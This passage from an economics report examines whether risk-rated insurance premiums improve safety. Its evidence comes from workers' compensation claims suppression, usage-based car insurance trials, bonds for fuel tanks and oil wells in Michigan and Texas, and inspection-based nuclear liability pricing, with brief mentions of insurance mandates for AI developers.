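Petrie's estimate of the problem's scale is weaker. The Safety Mag's *‘Moral crisis’* reports that Petrie used the British Columbia survey to estimate 45,000 unreported lost-time injuries in 2019, but that figure covers all under-claiming. If pressure explained 14.3% of it, as in the survey, suppression would account for about 6,400 of those injuries. Sorensen, in *Petrie addendum offers more confusion than clarity on claims suppression*, also notes that suppression was not the main reason for under-claiming in the survey, and reports that a construction industry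 representative objects to the survey's small sample. The 20,264 claims without an employer's report are also ambiguous, because an employer may not have known about the injury or may have gone out of business, and these claims all reached WorkSafeBC anyway. It is still hard to see why none of them deserved an investigation.

WorkSafeBC denies that experience rating encourages suppression and regards it as an incentive to prevent injuries. Experience rating can do both, because an employer saves the same amount on its premium whether it prevents a claim or hides one. Which it chooses depends on what each costs. Petrie also goes too far in claiming that the last 25 years provide no evidence of a safety benefit, given the RAND result and two reviews that found moderate evidence. Lost-time claims at British Columbia's construction firms fell from 7.3 per 100 workers in 1992 to 3 in 2024, and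 industry representatives cite this decline in defense of the system. But automation, stricter safety rules and other changes have reduced claims over the long run in many places, so the trend is not enough to determine what experience rating contributed.

Under Petrie's alternative, collective liability, the employers in an industry would share the cost of claims. An employer could then no longer lower its premium by hiding an injury, or by preventing one. Petrie therefore points to the Yukon, where the premium system puts more emphasis on controlling hazards. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *Manitoba takes measures to address claims suppression, review assessment rate model*, a 2014 review in Manitoba similarly recommended less aggressive experience rating and some credit for good prevention and return-to-work programs. This form of practice rating would give employers less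 reason to hide injuries, but the authorities would have to judge programs more accurately than Pennsylvania's insurers did.

### Contested claims and outsourced risks

Employers can also lower their recorded losses by contesting the claims that workers do file. Workers' compensation was meant to spare both sides a court argument about fault, but an employer whose premium depends on a claim has a reason to dispute it. According to Mansfield's summary of the literature, these disputes expose injured workers to repeated medical examinations, surveillance by private investigators and delays in payment. Contesting false claims keeps premiums fair, however, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell an honest objection from an attempt to wear the worker down. Saunders and colleagues examined 601 claims that WorkSafeBC had rejected or suspended or that workers had abandoned, and found signs of possible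 suppression in 2.3% to 8.3% of them. The lower figure counts cases where a doctor had recommended at least seven days off and the employer objected to the claim.

Firms can also reduce the claims on their own records by giving dangerous work to someone else. If a warehouse hires temporary workers from an agency to unload its trucks, their injuries may appear on the agency's record. Injured Workers Online's *Experience rating*, a page from a campaigning group, blames experience rating for the growth of such agencies in Ontario, and Mansfield also lists the practice. In theory, the agency's premium should rise, and the agency should pass the cost back to the warehouse. But the agency does not control how the warehouse is run, and temporary workers in British Columbia were more likely than others not to claim at all. In a study that compares firms, the warehouse would look safer even if the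 work injured as many people as before.

Mansfield adds that experience rating is difficult, if not impossible, to apply to diseases that develop slowly. A mod usually reflects about three years of claims. If an employer exposes workers to a harmful dust and they fall ill twenty years later, the mod will have done nothing to discourage the exposure, and the employer may no longer exist.

### Injuries that are hard to hide

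Counting deaths would avoid many of these problems, since an employer can hardly hide a death or pass it off as a minor injury, but deaths are rare. Suppose 15,000 employers with 20 workers each become subject to stronger experience rating, and 4 in every 100,000 workers die on the job each year. These employers would have 12 deaths a year, or 36 in three years. An 8% improvement in safety would prevent about three of those 36 deaths, while chance alone would typically move the three-year total by six in either direction. Researchers would need about 625 deaths, or 52 years of data from these employers, to distinguish an 8% fall clearly from chance.

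Amputations and fractures that put a worker in the hospital may be a good compromise measure. They are far more common than deaths, and the hospital records them whether or not anyone files a claim. A study that linked these records to employers' mods could test the California results without relying on what employers and workers chose to report. It would have to count temporary workers' injuries at the workplace where they happened, even if another firm employed the workers.

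## Car insurance priced on how people drive

A car insurer can now record almost every minute a customer spends at the wheel, whereas a workers' compensation insurer learns about accidents from claims and about precautions from occasional visits.

Car insurers adjust premiums to a driver's risk in three main ways. Most use experience rating, and some charge by the mile. The third way is usage-based insurance, in which a phone app or a device in the car records speed, braking, mileage and hours of driving. The insurer uses a score based on these records to set later premiums. This is practice rating based on months of observation rather than a single inspection.

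### Surcharges after an accident

French law sets the formula insurers use to adjust premiums for past accidents. Each at-fault claim raises the premium by 25%, and each year without one lowers it by 5%. A driver who pays €400 a year would pay €500 after one claim and €625 after a second, so the second claim adds more than the first. If drivers respond to this cost, they should drive more carefully after a claim.

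Drivers who have just had a claim usually go on to have more claims than other drivers. This tells us little about incentives, because a careless driver is more likely both to have had a claim and to have another. Economists call this selection, meaning that the groups differ because different people are in them. To find moral hazard, economists have to show that the same person drives differently when an accident costs that person more or less.

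The timing of claims can help show whether people drive more carefully after a claim. If a claim doesn't change how people drive, then among drivers with exactly one claim in a given year, that claim is as likely to fall in November as in February, for good and bad drivers alike. If a claim makes people more careful, drivers who had one in February are less likely to have a second, which would remove them from the group, so the group's claims will cluster early in the year. Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Dynamic Insurance Data*, developed tests based on how claims depend on earlier claims, and found no evidence of moral hazard in French car insurance.

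The economist Mark Israel objected in *Do We Drive More Safely When Accidents are More Expensive?* (2004) that the French test is valid only if a claim affects later claims solely through the premium. An accident may also frighten a driver into taking more care, or put the car in a repair shop for a month, and either would look like a response to the price. If an accident instead made a driver nervous and hesitant, and so more likely to crash, it could hide a real response.

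A later study, Ceccarini's *Does experience rating matter in reducing accident probabilities?* (2008), concluded that the cost of an accident has an important effect on how likely drivers are to have one. Abbring, Chiappori and Zavadil's *Better Safe than Sorry?* (2008) also found moral hazard, in Dutch data, but at least part of it was in what drivers claimed for rather than in how they drove. A driver with a €300 scratch may pay for the repair themselves if a claim would add €125 a year to their premium for several years. This is legal and usually harmless, unlike an employer pressuring an injured worker not to claim, but both reduce the number of recorded claims without reducing accidents.

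Weisburd's *Identifying moral hazard in car insurance contracts* (2015) a used a difference in drivers' coverage, rather than the timing of claims. In Israel, employers often provide car insurance as a benefit, so the employer's choice determines how much of an accident's cost the driver bears. Weisburd estimated that each $100 reduction in that cost raised the probability of an accident by 1.7 percentage points, or about 10% of the average. This is the strongest sign in this section that drivers respond to the cost of accidents. But the data come from an insurer, and a driver who bears less of the cost also has less reason to leave a small accident unreported.

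### Six months with a device in the car

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies the first major American monitoring program, using one insurer's records on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug a small device into their car for up to six months. It recorded mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, and the insurer sent drivers feedback during that time. Customers who signed up got an average of 4.6% off their first premium. Their driving score then raised or lowered later premiums. The average change was a discount of about 7%, but a bad score could bring a surcharge.

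Jin and Vasserman could not see how customers had driven before joining, so they compared monitored drivers' claims during and after monitoring. If monitoring had made people drive more safely, their claims should rise once it ended. They used unmonitored customers to account for changes that affected all customers.

During the first six months, drivers who completed monitoring had 1.4 fewer liability claims per 100 drivers than similar customers without the device. After monitoring ended, their claims rose by 0.9 per 100 relative to the other group. Jin and Vasserman therefore estimate that changed behavior accounted for 0.9 of the original gap, or 64%. The remaining 0.5 reflects selection, because safer drivers were more likely to sign up. Comparing the two groups only during monitoring would have overstated the improvement by more than half.

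The drop of 0.9 claims means the same drivers had 23% fewer claims while monitored than afterwards. Jin and Vasserman got the better-known figure of 30% by scaling this effect up to a full six months, since drivers had completed about 142 days of monitoring on average.

This evidence is better than most of the evidence on workers' compensation, partly because it counts liability claims, which involve another person who has no interest in protecting the driver's discount. The main weakness is that drivers chose when to take part. Someone who expected to drive less than usual for six months, perhaps while working from home, had a good reason to accept monitoring, and that person's claims would have risen later anyway. The analysis also covers only customers who stayed with the insurer for 18 months. Collard-Wexler (2019) questioned this restriction in *Discussion of "Buying Data from Consumers"*.

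The improvement did not last after monitoring ended. After the initial rise in claims, formerly monitored drivers followed the same trend as everyone else, but their scores still predicted who would have accidents. In the six months after monitoring, the best-scoring fifth of drivers had 60% fewer claims than unmonitored customers, and the worst-scoring fifth had 40% more.

Monitoring gave the insurer six months of safer driving and information about which customers were safe that stayed useful for much longer. The insurer based the discount on the claims it expected after monitoring ended, so it rewarded customers for being good drivers and only indirectly for improving. An insurer that mainly wanted to prevent crashes would have kept monitoring its customers.

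### Why few drivers signed up

Only 10% to 20% of drivers completed the program. Of those who started, 27% dropped out, nearly all of them in the first two months, when they could leave without a penalty and the insurer was telling them what discount to expect.

Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would have given up $93 to avoid monitoring, counting the loss of privacy, the inconvenience and the effort of driving more carefully. The two discounts were worth less than that. On the average six-month premium of $632, they come to about $29 and $44, or $73 in the first year, so it isn't surprising that most people declined. Safer drivers minded monitoring less, which strengthened the selection of safer drivers into the program.

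Low take-up greatly reduces monitoring's overall effect on road safety. If 15% of new customers complete monitoring and make 0.9 fewer claims per 100 drivers, total claims among new customers fall by about 3%, and the reduction lasts only six months.

Monitoring programs had less than 4% of the American market in 2014, according to an industry estimate cited by Jin and Vasserman. Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026) reports that one in four drivers now opts in. The 30% figure may not hold for all of them, since early volunteers may have been the people who could most easily change how they drove.

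Competition between insurers also affects how many drivers accept monitoring. The insurer in the study kept its scores private, so a rival could not copy its discounts for safe drivers. In Jin and Vasserman's model, requiring the insurer to share its scores would lead it to offer less for signing up, and fewer drivers would do so. They estimate the program's total benefit at about $13 per driver a year, roughly two-thirds of it from safer driving. According to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), the benefit would rise to about $21 if the insurer paid customers more to sign up and less for good scores.

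### Trials of feedback and payment

Drivers in a monitoring program know that someone is watching, see their own mistakes and can save money. Insurers' records cannot show which of these affects how they drive. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have tested some of these factors separately in randomized trials.

*Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Delgado, Ebert and colleagues, 2024) reports a seven-week trial with 2,020 customers of Progressive, a large American insurer. An app recorded how long every driver handled their phone while driving, and the median was 216 seconds per hour. Phone handling did not affect their premiums at the time. The control group got neither feedback nor a reward.

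| What drivers received | Change in phone use, seconds per hour of driving (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Weekly comparison with similar drivers | −22 (−51 to 6) |
| Up to $50 at the end | −18 (−46 to 10) |
| Both | −38 (−69 to −8) |
| Weekly comparison, with up to $50 in weekly payments they could lose | −56 (−87 to −26) |
| The same, with up to $100 | −42 (−72 to −13) |

Feedback and a delayed reward may each have had a modest effect that the trial was too small to detect, although Delgado and colleagues conclude that neither worked alone. In the table, the separate effects of 22 and 18 seconds add up to about the same as the 38 seconds for the combination. The $50 at the end is the closest of these to an ordinary insurance discount, and its effect was the smallest and least certain.

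Doubling the weekly payments did not help, and the quarter of drivers who used their phones most did not improve in any group. Once the rewards and feedback stopped, no group differed significantly from the control group.

Drivers could also cheat by reclassifying a trip in the app as one they had taken as a passenger. Delgado and colleagues checked for this by using the app's original classifications, and the same three groups still showed significant reductions. Few studies of workers' compensation have been able to check reporting this directly.

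A later trial produced a longer-lasting change. *A randomized trial of behavioral interventions yielding sustained reductions in distracted driving* (Ebert, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,653 Progressive customers who handled their phones for at least two minutes per hour. Over ten weeks, those who got a phone mount, tips and a weekly game with a competition cut their phone use by 20.5% compared with the control group. Adding payments raised the reduction to 27.6%. Both groups maintained their reductions for the 25 to 65 days left in their insurance rating period.

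By the second trial, Progressive had begun to count phone use when setting premiums, according to the team's summary of both trials, *Comparative Effectiveness of Alternative Smartphone-Based Nudges to Reduce Cellphone Use While Driving*. Every driver in that trial, including the control group, therefore already had a financial reason to use their phone less. The game and the payments reduced phone use beyond whatever effect the premium already had. But the follow-up ended with the rating period, so it could not show whether drivers kept using their phones less once phone use stopped affecting the price.

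The most recent of the three trials imitated a complete usage-based program. In *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving*, Ebert, McDonald and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,449 drivers across the United States. For twelve weeks, three groups received weekly messages about their driving and could earn up to $100. A smartphone app recorded a fourth group's driving, but that group received no feedback or rewards. Compared with the fourth group, the other three spent 11% to 13% less time speeding, braked hard 16% to 21% less often and accelerated rapidly 16% to 25% less often.

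In a trial led by Jeffrey Ebert, drivers' phone use did not change. Ebert blames the app's scoring, which in effect gave the average driver an "A" for phone use even though that driver handled a phone for 6% of driving time. If he is right, drivers were responding to their scores rather than to the danger, and a badly designed score can lead them to work on the wrong things.

Six weeks after the rewards ended, all three groups were still speeding less. The differences in hard braking and rapid acceleration remained statistically significant in only one group, though the others' rates were still lower than the control group's. This looks more hopeful than the insurer's data, where the improvement disappeared, but the app was still recording these drivers and six weeks is a short time.

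None of this establishes that drivers crashed less. In the 2025 trial's final survey, 5.2% of drivers in both the feedback and control groups reported a crash in the previous 18 weeks. This result means little because the trial was far too small and the 18 weeks included six before the feedback began. The trial would have needed nearly 30,000 drivers in each group to reliably detect a 10% fall in crashes. Ebert's estimate that universal enrollment could prevent 300,000 American crashes a year therefore extrapolates from how people drove.

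The trials assigned drivers at random but provided almost no evidence about crashes, while Jin and Vasserman's insurer records included tens of thousands of claims from drivers who had chosen to take part. *FEEDBACK trial* (Stevenson, Mortimer and colleagues, 2023) describes an Australian trial designed to test whether feedback and financial incentives reduce crashes. It could combine random assignment with evidence on crashes.

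### Charging by the mile

These trials measured behavior per hour or per mile, so they could not show whether people drove less. Drivers with an ordinary policy have little reason to drive less, because someone who has paid a yearly premium of $1,200 pays no more for insurance after taking another trip, even though the trip adds to the risk of a crash.

The economist Aaron Edlin has argued for charging for car insurance by the mile. For a person who drives 12,000 miles a year, a $1,200 annual premium would become 10 cents a mile, about the cost of fuel for a car that gets 30 miles per gallon when gas is $3 a gallon. This would give the driver a reason to skip trips worth less than the risk they create. Edlin also points out that a car on the road raises other drivers' risk of a crash, whoever is at fault. A per-mile premium that covered only a customer's own expected claims would leave out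 part of this added risk, so people would still drive too much.

The argument is sound, but there is little direct evidence on how much less people would drive. In a 2019 draft of their paper, Jin and Vasserman cite a study by Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu of another American monitoring program, in which customers drove more safely but did not drive less. This is a weak test of Edlin's proposal, because where mileage is only one part of a score, a customer may save almost nothing by leaving the car at home for a day, and may not know how much they would save.

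### Why driving is easier to price than most risks

The average driver in Jin and Vasserman's data had a liability claim about once every ten years, so one driver's claims record is a weak predictor of their future claims. Risky driving is far more frequent than claims. Before participants in the 2025 trial received feedback, they braked hard about nine times per 100 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 200 miles a week would brake hard more than 400 times in six months, enough for an insurer to distinguish a driver who often brakes hard from one who had a bad week.

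Frequent measurements are useful only if they predict accidents, and car insurers can check this unusually quickly because they cover so many drivers. Jin and Vasserman's main comparison included about 755,000 drivers in each six-month period, who would have had roughly 38,000 liability claims at the average rate. That was enough to establish that a driver whose score was one standard deviation worse than average had 29% more claims in the next period. Pennsylvania's insurers needed far longer to learn whether their discounts for workplace precautions matched later losses.

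Drivers also get feedback quickly. A device can beep as soon as they brake too hard, and an app can send them a score the same week, whereas an employer may wait two years for an accident to affect its premium. An insurer that gives too much weight to braking and too little to phone use should be able to see the mistake in a year or two of claims, and can change the score for the next renewal.

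## Compulsory cover for firms that could not pay for the harm they cause

Most places require drivers to carry liability insurance, partly because few drivers could pay for a serious crash out of their savings. Many firms also could not pay for the harm they might cause. Economists call such firms judgment-proof, because a court can order them to pay but cannot collect money they do not have.

The firm in the earlier example has a 2% yearly chance of causing $10 million of harm, which it can cut to 1% for $60,000 a year. If the firm owns only $2 million, an accident costs it $2 million and puts it out of business, and the victims bear the other $8 million. The $60,000 precaution then lowers the firm's own expected yearly payments by only $20,000, from $40,000 to $20,000, so the firm does not take it. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $6 million to lose.

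In the standard analysis, Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), judgment-proof firms take too little care and engage too much in dangerous activities. If this firm earned $50,000 a year before accident costs, its owner would keep it open, because it expects to pay for only $40,000 of the $200,000 in expected harm it causes. It also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, since full cover would cost $200,000 and save it only that $40,000. A negligence rule helps somewhat, because a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing. This firm would save the whole $40,000, which still isn't enough to justify the precaution, but a firm with just over $3 million in assets would now find it worthwhile.

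### When compulsory cover helps and when it backfires

If the law makes the $2 million firm buy cover for the full $10 million, its own wealth no longer matters, and it faces the same choice as the fully insured firms in the earlier example. With a flat premium it still skips the $60,000 precaution, but it buys the precaution if doing so lowers its premium by $100,000.

Abraham and Schwarcz's objection does not apply to this case, because the firm takes a precaution that it would have skipped without insurance. The risk-rated premium therefore does more than offset the moral hazard that insurance creates.

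A flat premium can make firms less careful. Suppose another precaution would also cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point, but costs only $15,000. An uninsured firm takes the precaution because it saves $20,000 of its own money. Once a flat policy covers the whole loss, the firm saves nothing and drops the precaution. The plant that earns $50,000 would still close under the flat premium. Compulsory cover can therefore reduce the number of dangerous firms while making the remaining ones less careful.

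Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also concludes, in general terms, that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. The main alternative is to require firms to hold minimum assets. A firm with $6 million at stake would take the $60,000 precaution without an insurer monitoring it. But the rule would also exclude a firm with $2 million in assets that earned $250,000 a year, more than the harm it could be expected to cause.

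In *Minimum Asset Requirements And Compulsory Liability Insurances*, an earlier version of the same paper, Shavell (2002) also argues that asset requirements are desirable only when the victims are not the firm's customers. Customers who understand a danger can demand a lower price, but a neighbor whose drinking water the firm pollutes cannot.

The type of precaution matters too. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, study precautions that reduce the harm from an accident rather than its likelihood. A firm with $2 million in assets gains nothing from cutting the harm from $10 million to $5 million, because it would lose all of them either way. Kim and Koh find that the best policy may then be to ban judgment-proof parties from the activity altogether.

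### Fuel tanks in Michigan

In the late 1980s, the US government began requiring gas stations and other owners of underground fuel tanks to have at least $1 million of cover for leaks. A leak can contaminate drinking water, and cleaning up a bad one can cost more than a small station will ever earn. Owners protested that private insurance was scarce and expensive, so many states set up public funds to pay for cleanups. An owner typically paid $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and a gasoline tax of about one cent a gallon paid for most of the rest.

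By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and required owners to buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares Michigan with Illinois and Indiana, which also kept its fund.

Private insurers based premiums on risks that tank owners could reduce. One insurer's basic rate ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and a past leak added 10% to 20%. A double-walled tank cost about $3,000 more than a single-walled one but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year early saved a station about $3,300 in premiums, while paying for the new tanks a year sooner cost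 it roughly $2,700.

| Reported leaks a year per 100 sites, including closed ones | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 per 100 sites more than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues calculate that this amounts to about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years and $400 million less in cleanup costs.

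That calculation assumes that, without the switch, Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks as Illinois's. But Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, and federal rules required owners everywhere to upgrade or close their old tanks by the end of 1998, so its rate may have fallen more than Illinois's anyway. If Michigan would have matched Illinois's percentage fall, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, or 27% of the number expected without it. The finding still holds, but the $400 million figure looks too high.

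Station owners have less reason to hide leaks than employers have to hide injuries under workers' compensation. Reporting a leak might add a few hundred dollars a year to a station's premium, but the insurer paid most of the cleanup, which typically cost $60,000 to $100,000. The fine for not reporting was $11,000 a day. Someone would probably find an unreported leak eventually, because states inspect the ground when an owner removes a tank and buyers usually test a site before buying it.

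The timing of reports could also have distorted the comparison. Michigan's legislature voted in 1994 to close the fund, which gave owners a reason to find and report leaks while the state would still pay. A rush to do so would have raised the earlier rate and lowered the later one. This probably explains only part of the result, since Michigan's rate was consistently above Illinois's through 1995 and below it in most years afterward.

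A more basic limitation is that only one of the three states, Michigan, changed its policy. Although the data cover about 236,000 tanks, anything else that happened only in Michigan around 1995 could have affected all the tanks there at once. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?*, looked at more states. They argue that fines do little to deter small firms that can go bankrupt, and that regulators cannot monitor every firm. According to Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, they found fewer leaks in seven states after owners had to buy private insurance, although it is hard to tell from state totals how individual firms responded.

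The three-state study shows some of this. The share of gas stations still operating fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois, so Michigan's greater improvement did not come simply from closing more stations. About half of the difference between the states came from Michigan stations that stayed open. They removed 16% of their tanks, and their number of tanks over 20 years old stayed level while it rose 31% in Illinois. The other half came from stations that closed, because Michigan's leakiest ones closed sooner. The split is approximate, since installation dates are missing for more than half of Illinois's tanks.

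Owners who got rid of their oldest tanks were doing what the premiums encouraged. But besides changing how premiums varied, the switch ended a large subsidy, and some insurers refused to cover old steel tanks at any price. An unsubsidized flat premium might have led some of the same struggling stations to close, but it would have given the others no reason to replace a tank early.

### Bonds for Texas oil and gas wells

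When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it with cement so that it cannot pollute groundwater. A company whose wells are nearly exhausted may prefer to go out of business and leave them to the state, which calls them orphan wells. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond. Nearly all bought a surety bond, in which an insurer promises to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the producer fails to clean up. Unlike a liability insurer, the bond's seller can then demand the money back from the producer, although this right is worth little if the producer is bankrupt.

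A producer with up to ten wells could cover them all with a $25,000 bond. At the usual rate of 1% to 2.5%, the bond cost $250 to $625 a year. A producer with weak finances or a poor safety record might pay 15%, or $3,750, and also have to put up collateral. A fifth of Texas producers had oil and gas revenues below about $27,000 a year, so the higher price would have taken at least 14% of their revenues.

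Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened after the rule took effect. Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual license, in a month set by the date of its first filing. The month in which a producer came under the rule therefore had nothing to do with how well it was run, which makes the evidence on closures unusually good.

Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports that about 10% of producers left the industry in a normal year and that the bond requirement pushed out another 5% to 7%. In the year the rule took effect, 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left, compared with 7% of the largest fifth. Louisiana, a neighboring state with a similar industry, had no such jump in exits.

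The producers that left were riskier than those that stayed. In the 2015 version of the study, Boomhower found that they had 42% more rule violations per well. For 22% of them, plugging all their wells would have cost more than twice their yearly revenue, compared with 9.5% of those that stayed.

Pollution also appears to have fallen. Departing producers orphaned about 16 wells a month before the requirement and about three a month afterward. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25%, and by 33% among the smallest four-fifths of producers. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that large producers' violations hardly changed, as the theory predicts for firms that could already pay for their damage. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by 66% to 69% in Texas, or by 51% after Boomhower allowed for changes in Louisiana.

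These results are weaker evidence than those on closures because they mostly compare Texas before and after the law. Boomhower checked the state's other rule changes from those years and found them mainly procedural. Even so, the bonds probably don't explain the whole fall in blowouts. The smallest producers, which together accounted for a fifth of Texas's output, had only about 40% of the blowouts, so the total could not have halved unless larger producers, for whom bonds were cheap, also had fewer. The fall in orphan wells is stronger evidence that the bonds worked, because small producers had left almost all of those wells and the fall came just as departing producers started to have bonds.

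Closures seem to account for only a little of the improvement in violations. In an earlier version of Boomhower's paper, violations per well fell 16% among producers that stayed and 19% overall, though the estimates are imprecise. Small producers that stayed also cut their output by about 5%. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records, so the wells often kept operating under an owner with more to lose.

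Texas extended its bond requirement from a few producers to all of them and never tried a flat price, so the study cannot isolate the effect of risk rating. A bond's price depends on the producer's ability to pay as well as how careful it is, so a rich but careless producer could pay 1% while a careful one with little money paid much more. Some of the small producers that left may have been safe, which is the problem Shavell warned of.

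### How firms avoid the full cost

Compulsory cover is easiest to enforce when a firm needs a government's permission to operate. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a large oil tanker entering American waters must have a certificate of financial responsibility, which shows that an insurer or another guarantor will pay for a spill up to a set amount. The Coast Guard can turn away or detain a ship without this certificate. People harmed by a spill can claim directly from the guarantor, so they can recover money even if the shipowner goes bankrupt.

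A certificate is of limited use if the required amount is too low. Suppose the law made the $2 million firm buy only $2 million of cover. Taking the $60,000 precaution would cut a risk-rated premium by $20,000 and save the firm another $20,000 in expected losses above the policy limit. The total saving of $40,000 is less than the precaution costs, so the firm still wouldn't take it. The limit would have to be at least $4 million for the savings to cover the cost.

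Actual limits can be much further below the likely cost. Under the Texas rules that Boomhower studied, a $250,000 bond was enough for a producer with more than 100 wells. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the typical cost of plugging at $20,000 to $180,000 per well, so plugging 100 wells would cost at least eight times the bond. An insurer that stands to lose only $250,000 has no reason to charge for costs above that amount. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that the state still has nearly 8,900 orphan wells.

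A company can also pass a liability on to someone who will never pay it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that American wells with low revenue change owners especially often and tend to go to companies with lower revenue. The new owners are less likely to plug the wells. The wells also produce about as much as similar wells that kept the same owner, which suggests that the buyers are not simply better at running old wells.

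Many rules let a firm insure itself. Federal rules allow large fuel companies to do this for their tanks if they pass a strict financial test. This is reasonable while the firm can pay for a leak, but a firm that passes the test may be broke by the time a leak appears. A bill introduced in the Texas Legislature in 2025 would have required the state to accept self-insurance, or a parent company's guarantee, for pits that hold wastewater from oil and gas wells.

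A captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures, can have the same weakness. The premium stays within the group, and unless the captive buys reinsurance, no outsider loses money by misjudging the firm's risk. Partly for this reason, Trout would not let AI developers use pure captives to meet an insurance mandate.

Governments may weaken the incentive when the price of private cover threatens small businesses. In 2025, Wyoming set aside $45 million to start a public pool for oil and gas producers, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025). Small companies make up about 80% of the state's registered operators. If the pool charges careless and careful producers the same rate, it will recreate the problem Michigan had with its tanks.

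Public funds also have difficulty refusing claims. William Foskett, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Yin and colleagues that states did not always use their power to withhold money from tank owners who had broken the technical rules. Owners and legislators saw payment as an entitlement, and refusing it would have left the polluted ground uncleaned.

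## Nuclear liability insurance: pricing by inspection

American nuclear operators must also buy liability cover, but their insurers have almost no serious accidents to learn from. The only pool that sells this cover sends engineers to inspect each plant and adjusts the premium based on what they find. This is the closest working example of pricing based on safety practices where serious losses are very rare, and some writers want to copy it for AI developers.

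### Who pays for an accident

In the 1950s, electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and insurers were reluctant to provide it. Unlike a car insurer, a nuclear insurer would have had only a handful of customers and no record of claims, and a single loss could have ruined it. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that insurers responded by forming a pool in which each company took a share of every policy. The pool offered $60 million of cover, four times as much as insurers had ever made available to another American industry.

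A severe accident could cost far more than that. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to carry insurance, capped their liability and promised government money for claims above the private cover. In 1975, it began to shift this second part of the cost from the government to the operators. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current arrangement:

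- Each site carries $500 million of private liability insurance.
- If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million. No reactor has to pay more than $24.7 million a year.
- With 95 reactors taking part, these sources would provide at most $16.3 billion, which is also the cap on the industry's liability for the accident. Congress would decide whether to pay victims anything more.

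After a severe release of radiation, operators must also give up most of their legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

No American nuclear accident has exhausted a site's private insurance. The worst, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, led to payments of about $71 million. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public.

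The shared charge is the same for a careful operator as for a careless one, and this greatly weakens the incentive that insurance can provide. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that does $10 billion of harm to the public, and a precaution would halve it. The precaution then prevents $500,000 of expected harm a year. If each reactor has a different owner, the saving is divided as follows:

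| Who pays | Share of the $10 billion | Yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The site's insurers | $500 million | $25,000 |
| The reactor's own operator | $100 million | $5,000 |
| Operators of the other 94 reactors | $9.4 billion | $470,000 |

Even if the insurers passed on their whole saving, the operator would gain only $30,000 a year, or 6% of the benefit to the public. The economist Anthony Heyes argues that the Act has largely removed individual operators' liability for damage outside their plants, and this example supports him. But an operator could also lose a reactor worth billions of dollars, which may be a stronger reason for care than any liability premium. The other operators would gain far more from the precaution than the one that pays for it, so they have good reason to press each other to be safe.

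### From an inspection to a premium

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) now runs the pool on behalf of 23 insurance companies. Arceneaux and colleagues, drawing on information from ANI, say that its underwriters rely mainly on judgment because they have too few losses for a statistical estimate. The underwriters consider a reactor's type, use, size, location, operating history and containment (the structure meant to keep radiation in). Size and location usually affect the premium most. Insuring a large reactor near a city costs more than insuring a small one in the countryside, and the operator can do little to change a reactor's size or location after building it.

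Operating history is the part an operator can improve. It includes releases of radiation, abnormal events and the plant's record with regulators. ANI compares each reactor with all the others it insures, then gives a credit or adds a charge.

Inspections supply much of the information for pricing. Engineers at American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) evaluate plants for rating purposes and recommend ways to make losses less likely or less severe, according to the insurer's *Engineering for Safety*. ANI uses the results for a form of practice rating. Trout reports that it turns them into an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's base premium.

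The inspections cover more than the risk of a meltdown. Forbes (1980), an employee of American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), wrote that claims over workers' routine exposure to radiation were becoming a more realistic source of losses, and that inspectors concentrated on a plant's programs and management. ANI still lists workers' radiation protection and releases into the environment among its engineers' concerns. A good score may therefore reflect everyday radiation control more than the chance of a catastrophe. However, ANI covers most workers' claims under a separate policy, for which it charged every reactor a flat $67,000 in 2019.

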